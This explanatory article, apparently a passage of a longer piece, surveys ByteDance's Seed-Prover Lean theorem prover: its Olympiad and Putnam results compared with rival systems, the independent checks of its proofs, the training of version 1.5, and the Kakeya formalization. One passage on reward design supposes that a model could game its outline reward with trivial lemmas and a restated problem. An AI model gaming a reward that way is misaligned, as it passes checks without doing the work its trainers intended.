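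AlphaGeometry 2 therefore solved 19 of the 29 problems it tried, or 66%, while Seed-Geometry solved 22 of the full 39, or 56%. A fair comparison would use only the 29. Seed-Geometry's score on those is 22 minus the number it solved among the ten extra problems. If it solved three of the ten, the systems are tied at 19, and if it solved more, AlphaGeometry 2 is ahead. According to ByteDance's results, Seed-Geometry solved at least seven of the 20 problems that AlphaGeometry 2 failed or never tried. If those seven were spread evenly, three or four would be among the ten extra problems, leaving Seed-Geometry tied or one problem behind. However, the extra problems may be unusually hard to express or solve, so Seed-Geometry could still be slightly ahead.

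In December 2025, InternGeometry solved 44 of the 50 problems in IMO-AG-50. It used about 13,000 training examples, or 0.006% of the number used for Seed-Geometry. Most of the other six problems involve calculations that engines of this type cannot handle.

### Other systems at the 2025 Olympiad

Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved Problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 points, according to Willison (2025), *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Both wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Google's model, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, kept to the contestants' time limit of 4.5 hours per session, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. TweakTown's *Google's Gemini Deep Think AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad* quotes the Olympiad's president confirming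 Google's score.

Seed-Prover had much more time than the models that worked in ordinary language, but scored lower. Contestants work for nine hours in total, while Seed-Prover had three days before the deadline and needed all three for Problems 3 and 4. (Seed-Prover 1.5 later proved the first five problems in 16.5 hours.) Seed-Prover also needed people to translate the problems, while those models did not.

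Seed-Prover's Lean proofs can be checked automatically, whereas human judges had to evaluate the proofs from Google and OpenAI. *Aristotle* argues that checking a complicated written proof can be almost as hard as finding one. Its example is an informal draft from Harmonic's own attempt at Problem 4, which confused sequences that decrease at some point with sequences that decrease at every step. The error was easy to miss in prose, but Harmonic's system had to repair it before Lean would accept the proof.

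Harmonic's Aristotle is the closest comparison, since it also produced formal proofs. It solved Problems 1 to 5 under similar conditions: people translated the statements by hand, a language model proposed the answers, and a separate program handled geometry outside Lean. Like Seed-Prover, it breaks problems into lemmas and reuses the proved ones in later attempts. The main difference is that Aristotle searches for a proof one step at a time, guided by a proof in ordinary language, while Seed-Prover writes whole proofs.

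Aristotle also kept training on its own attempts while it worked on the contest problems. Before the Olympiad, Harmonic had found that this training let the model solve some difficult problems that the original model could not solve with the same search budget. Aristotle's search model has more than 200 billion parameters, and many copies of the system ran in parallel. The two results show that both ways of writing proofs can reach this level, but not which is more efficient, because neither company used a fixed, comparable amount of computation.

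### Independent checks of the Lean files

ByteDance published the Lean proofs of Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5, so outsiders can check them without access to the model. Gu and colleagues, mainly at Meta, checked them while testing their proof-shortening system. They split each file into its lemmas and theorems, shortened each proof and put the pieces back together.

| Problem | Original length (tokens) | Shortened length (tokens) | Reduction |
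|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,478 | 20,506 | 44% |
| 3 | 16,377 | 7,907 | 52% |
| 4 | 29,147 | 14,531 | 50% |
| 5 | 8,658 | 4,002 | 54% |

The researchers then ran SafeVerify, a tool that compares Lean files, and confirmed that all four shortened proofs still establish the original statements without tampering with Lean's environment. The large reductions also mean that the length of a Lean proof is a poor measure of how much mathematics it contains. It may be possible to shorten the proofs further, because the researchers kept every lemma and shortened only its proof. The process took about 3,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips per problem.

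The check also helps with the `apply?` bug, which could hide gaps in proofs compiled with Lean 4.14.0, the version ByteDance used. Before shortening the files, Gu and colleagues replaced any use of `apply?`, or the similar `exact?`, with the proof the tactic had found. This should have exposed any hidden gap, because there would have been no proof to insert.

SafeVerify would not catch an error in ByteDance's translation of the problems into Lean. Harmonic separately translated the same problems and published its versions, so outsiders can compare the two sets of statements. The check did not cover Problem 2 because its solution is not in Lean, so confidence in that proof depends on Seed-Geometry's engine and the official grading. Geometry engines can also have bugs. The paper on rule-based geometry recommends checking their proofs by hand because the original AlphaGeometry produced erroneous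 ones.

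## Seed-Prover 1.5 and the system's use in 2026

By late 2025, AI models could write ordinary mathematical proofs with far less computation than Lean proofs. *Seed-Prover 1.5* compares DeepSeekMath-V2, which works in ordinary language and scored nearly perfectly on the 2024 Putnam competition, with the Lean prover AlphaProof. AlphaProof solved only 56% of PutnamBench, whose problems are easier on average, and used about 500 days of computation per problem on Google's TPU chips. One reason for the gap is that formal proofs are longer. According to ByteDance's announcement of *Seed-Prover 1.5*, one line of ordinary mathematics typically becomes 4 to 10 lines of formal code.

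ByteDance still sees two advantages in formal proof. First, natural-language proofs of advanced results often skip steps or leave definitions vague, so mathematicians cannot fully trust them. Second, Lean gives reliable feedback automatically, which lets a model practice on a huge scale. Version 1.5 is partly a test of the second advantage, but it also takes its plans from a model that writes natural-language proofs, so some of its progress comes from the competing approach.

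### From a written proof to Lean lemmas

Version 1.5 divides the work among three models:

1. The natural-language prover, built from ByteDance's general model Doubao-Seed-1.6, writes a proof in ordinary language, organized into lemmas.
2. The sketch model translates this proof into a Lean outline. The outline states each lemma with `sorry` in place of its proof, then derives the theorem from the lemmas.
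3. The agent tries to prove or refute each lemma with a 3 × 3 budget. It can work on several lemmas in parallel.

If the agent refutes a lemma, the sketch model revises the outline. If the agent can neither prove nor refute it, the system treats the lemma as a new theorem, with its own written proof and outline. This splitting can go four levels deep. If that isn't enough, the search starts again from the top with the lemmas it has already proved, which allows another four levels.

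The paper prints the outline for Problem A2 of the 1999 Putnam, which asks for a proof that any real polynomial p that is never negative is a sum of squares of polynomials. One lemma covers the case p = 0. The other four are:

- If p is not zero, then p = h²q, where h and q are polynomials and q is positive everywhere.
- Any polynomial q that is positive everywhere can be written as f₁² + f₂².
- It follows that p is also a sum of two squares, namely (hf₁)² + (hf₂)².
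- A sum of two squares has the form that the problem asks for.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first two of these four, and the agent can work on them separately.

The agent sends Lean one lemma at a time instead of a whole proof. Once Lean accepts a lemma, the system stores it so the agent can use it without writing it out again. The agent can also search Mathlib for theorems by meaning and run Python programs. ByteDance's Zheng Yuan wrote that the system uses Python only a little, mainly to check calculations, in a Lean community forum discussion opened by a colleague (Zheng, 2025, *Seed Prover 1.5 proves 11 / 12 Putnam 2025 in 9 hours*). Each attempt can use up to 28 tool calls and about 64,000 tokens. When an attempt reaches its limit, the agent can summarize what it has learned and begin a new one from the summary.

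### How ByteDance trained the sketch model and the agent

Lean can check that an outline fits together, but not that its lemmas are true or useful, because their proofs are missing. ByteDance therefore combined Lean's verdict with the judgment of language models. An outline earns a reward of 1 if it meets all three of these conditions, and −1 otherwise:

- It contains at least three lemmas.
- Lean accepts it, apart from the gaps.
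- Its quality score is at least 0.7.

The natural-language prover first checks each lemma, and a single false one sets the outline's quality score to −1. ByteDance found this more efficient than refuting lemmas in Lean. A language model then gives the outline two marks out of 10, one for how well it breaks up the problem and one for how useful the lemmas are. The grading prompt weights these marks at 40% and 60%, then multiplies the result by the share of lemmas that the main proof uses, so marks of 8 and 9 give 8.6 if it uses them all. If it uses only four of five, the score drops to 6.9, which is just below the 0.7 threshold if 0.7 corresponds to 7 out of 10.

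The prompt also rules out outlines that put the whole theorem inside one lemma. Without that rule, the model might earn the reward by writing a few easy lemmas and one that restates the problem. AI judges can make mistakes, so this reward is less reliable than one based on Lean alone. However, a bad outline can only waste time, not lead to a false proof, because Lean still has to check the finished proof.

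ByteDance built the agent from the first Seed-Prover's model. It first taught the model tool use with synthetic examples, then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and −1 for a failure. The problems came from public datasets and from textbooks that ByteDance translated into Lean, including some from the Graduate Texts in Mathematics series. ByteDance removed problems that the model could already prove more than three times in a 4 × 8 search, and those it could not prove with any kind of prompt.

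Over more than 1,000 training steps, the agent's success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10, and the average length of an attempt fell from 28,000 to 17,000 tokens. The agent's score on 200 PutnamBench problems also rose, which suggests that memorization of the training problems doesn't fully explain the improvement. Long attempts, between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, still had a negative average score, meaning that more of them failed than succeeded.

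### Scores and compute

The next table compares the two versions. FATE-H and FATE-X each contain 100 algebra problems. FATE-H is at about the level of graduate courses, and FATE-X is at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond.

| System | Compute per problem | PutnamBench (of 660) | FATE-H | FATE-X | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Seed-Prover, medium setting | 18 H20-days | 331 | 35% | 9% | 30% or 39% |
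| Version 1.5, agent alone (8 × 8) | about 0.4 GPU-days | 359 | 57% | 10% | not given |
| Version 1.5, full system | 10 H20-days | 580 (87.9%) | 80% | 33% | 48% |

The agent alone did better on PutnamBench than the first version's medium setting. If ByteDance measured both in days on the same chip, the agent used about 45 times less compute. This is the best evidence for ByteDance's argument about training, since the agent had no sketch model. But it also had new tools, and the paper does not separate their effect from the effect of training.

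The full system solved 221 more PutnamBench problems than the agent alone, using about 25 times as much compute. On FATE-X, the agent barely improved on the first version, while the full system solved more than three times as many problems. Written plans and longer searches therefore seem to matter most on the hardest problems, but again the paper does not test them separately. ByteDance attributes the remaining failures at this level mainly to the problems' complexity and to gaps in Mathlib.

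The gain on CombiBench is either 9 or 18 points, because ByteDance's two papers give different scores for the first version of Seed-Prover. In the discussion that Zheng opened, Joseph Myers, who has worked on olympiad geometry in Lean, pointed out that the second paper does not specify which edition of CombiBench ByteDance used. Early editions had major errors that the maintainers later fixed, so a change of edition might explain the different scores.

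ByteDance reports that the number of PutnamBench problems solved grows log-linearly with compute, so each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of solved problems. The system found most of its proofs in the first few hours, but a few took up to 53 hours. At 10 H20-days per problem, the whole benchmark comes to 6,600 H20-days, or about 18 years on a single H20 chip.

This trend could not continue for long, because only 80 problems were left and some of their Lean statements may have been false. Zheng Yuan wrote that an AI checker had flagged some PutnamBench statements as mistranslated, but that people had done little to confirm this.

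### The 2025 Putnam and Olympiad problems

Version 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam, all except A5. The quickest two took half an hour each. The slowest, B1, took nine hours, although B1 is normally one of the easier problems. Contestants get six hours for the whole paper. ByteDance allowed up to 40 H20-days per problem, four times its figure for PutnamBench. Using all of that within nine hours would take more than 100 chips on a single problem.

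Two other Lean provers solved all 12 Putnam 2025 problems. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that its system solved eight by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12. Seed-Prover was faster than AxiomProver on the first three problems, taking 60, 30 and 120 minutes against AxiomProver's 110, 185 and 165, but the companies used different hardware.

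ByteDance also ran version 1.5 on the 2025 Olympiad problems, with about 20 H20-days of compute for each. The system proved Problem 5 in one hour, Problem 3 in five, Problem 4 in eight and Problem 1 in 16.5, whereas the first version needed days for Problems 1, 3 and 4. Seed-Geometry again solved Problem 2, and Problem 6 remained unsolved. ByteDance's own score for this run, which took place months after the contest, was 35 points.

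Myers argued that Problem 2 should not count as a result in Lean. He would prefer a general system that can solve geometry problems in Lean, since mathematics has too many specialized areas to build a separate solver for each.

### Open problems

ByteDance also tried version 1.5 on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which were unsolved for decades. The *Seed-Prover 1.5* paper lists 15 that the system proved and describes them as relatively simple. It leaves out others that a faulty Lean statement had made trivial or easier. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) takes a similar view of the Erdős problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026. It describes Problem 728, which is also on ByteDance's list, as a minor open problem solved with known methods. Another, Problem 397, turned out to have appeared in a 2012 Chinese Olympiad selection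 test.

Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to the Erdős problems, looking for proofs in ordinary language first. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on a system that translates proofs into Lean, DeepMind reported in December 2025 that its agent Aletheia had solved four of the problems autonomously. But of 200 candidate solutions with a clear verdict, only 13 (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". The LeanMarathon system later translated one of the four proofs into 8,513 lines of Lean with no gaps.

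ByteDance does not say how many of its 15 problems were still open, so the two totals are not comparable. The methods also fail in different ways. Lean would have rejected any invalid arguments among DeepMind's candidates, but it did not stop Seed-Prover from proving easier problems than the intended ones. AxiomProver had gone further by April 2026. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* credits it with solving and formalizing open research conjectures, including Fel's conjecture in algebra.

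ByteDance says its system is limited because competition problems are self-contained, while research depends on results from many papers. To do research, a system would have to find the relevant papers, reason from them, and translate both the papers and the new results into Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied to Zheng's post that he thought Mathlib could just about express the main result of his PhD thesis, written 30 years earlier, but was still far from being able to express the thesis's main intermediate results.

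### Formalizing the sticky Kakeya theorem

In 2026, ByteDance used Seed-Prover to translate research papers into Lean for a project on the Kakeya conjecture. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. A ball of diameter 1 is an example, but some Kakeya sets have zero volume. The conjecture is that even these sets have Hausdorff dimension 3 in three-dimensional space. Hausdorff dimension is a definition of dimension that allows fractional values.

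Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional conjecture in three papers between 2022 and 2025. They first proved it for "sticky" sets, roughly those in which segments with similar directions also lie close together, and later reduced the general case to this one. *The Work of Hong Wang* (2026) calls the sticky case "arguably the most significant step" in the proof. *A streamlined proof of the Kakeya set conjecture in ℝ³* (Guth, Wang and Zahl, 2026) simplifies the reduction but still relies on the sticky theorem.

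A team led by Shaoming Guo at Nankai University worked with ByteDance to formalize the three-dimensional sticky Kakeya theorem. *校企联合完成三维粘性挂谷猜想形式化验证* (刘 and 陈, 2026), in China Science Daily, reports that the proof has about 1.8 million lines of Lean and that Seed-Prover wrote about 90% of them. By then the system ran on a new base model, Seed-Evolving, with teams of agents working in parallel. Guo and three colleagues did the mathematical work and wrote some of the code. The finished proof is on GitHub.

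Wang and Zahl's papers already contained the main ideas of the proof, so Seed-Prover did not have to discover them. Formalizing the proof meant defining every object precisely, filling in the steps that experts leave out, and proving background results that Mathlib lacked. The project therefore shows that Seed-Prover can handle a very large formalization with expert guidance, but not that it could have found the proof.

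Writing 90% of the lines also doesn't mean doing 90% of the work, since choosing one good definition can matter more than writing thousands of routine lines. Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty too, as the shortened versions of Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs showed. Still, the scale is unusual. Math, Inc.'s system Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines to formalize another famous result, the sphere-packing proofs in dimensions 8 and 24.

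Nobody can realistically check 1.8 million lines for a wrong definition, but a later project makes such an error less worrying. *Numina Fuse* (2026) describes a separate formalization of the full three-dimensional conjecture. This formalization at first assumed the sticky result, and the researchers then replaced the assumption with the Nankai–ByteDance proof. The full conjecture is much easier to state than the sticky result, so experts can check its Lean version directly. If that statement is right and Lean accepts the combined proof, a wrong definition inside the sticky part cannot make the conclusion false.

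### Standings in 2026

Seed-Prover no longer leads PutnamBench. Logical Intelligence named ByteDance and Apple as the previous leaders when its Aleph prover solved 668 of 672 problems. By August 25, 2026, Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph had solved all 672, at an average of about six hours and $74 per problem. ByteDance reports chip time instead of dollar costs. If an H20 chip rented for $1 an hour, 10 H20-days would cost $240, but the real price may be quite different.

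With PutnamBench solved, harder tests are more useful for comparing the best provers. Lean's leaderboard, lean-eval, collects difficult theorems that Mathlib can already express or nearly express. Most have published proofs, so the benchmark mainly tests formalization rather than discovery. Seed-Prover ranked first on an earlier version of the leaderboard with 45 theorems, including Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and Burnside's theorem on finite groups. By mid-October 2026, AxiomProver ranked first with 264, including the full three-dimensional Kakeya theorem, and Humanifa ranked second with 262. The benchmark adds problems over time, so the earlier and later totals are not directly comparable.
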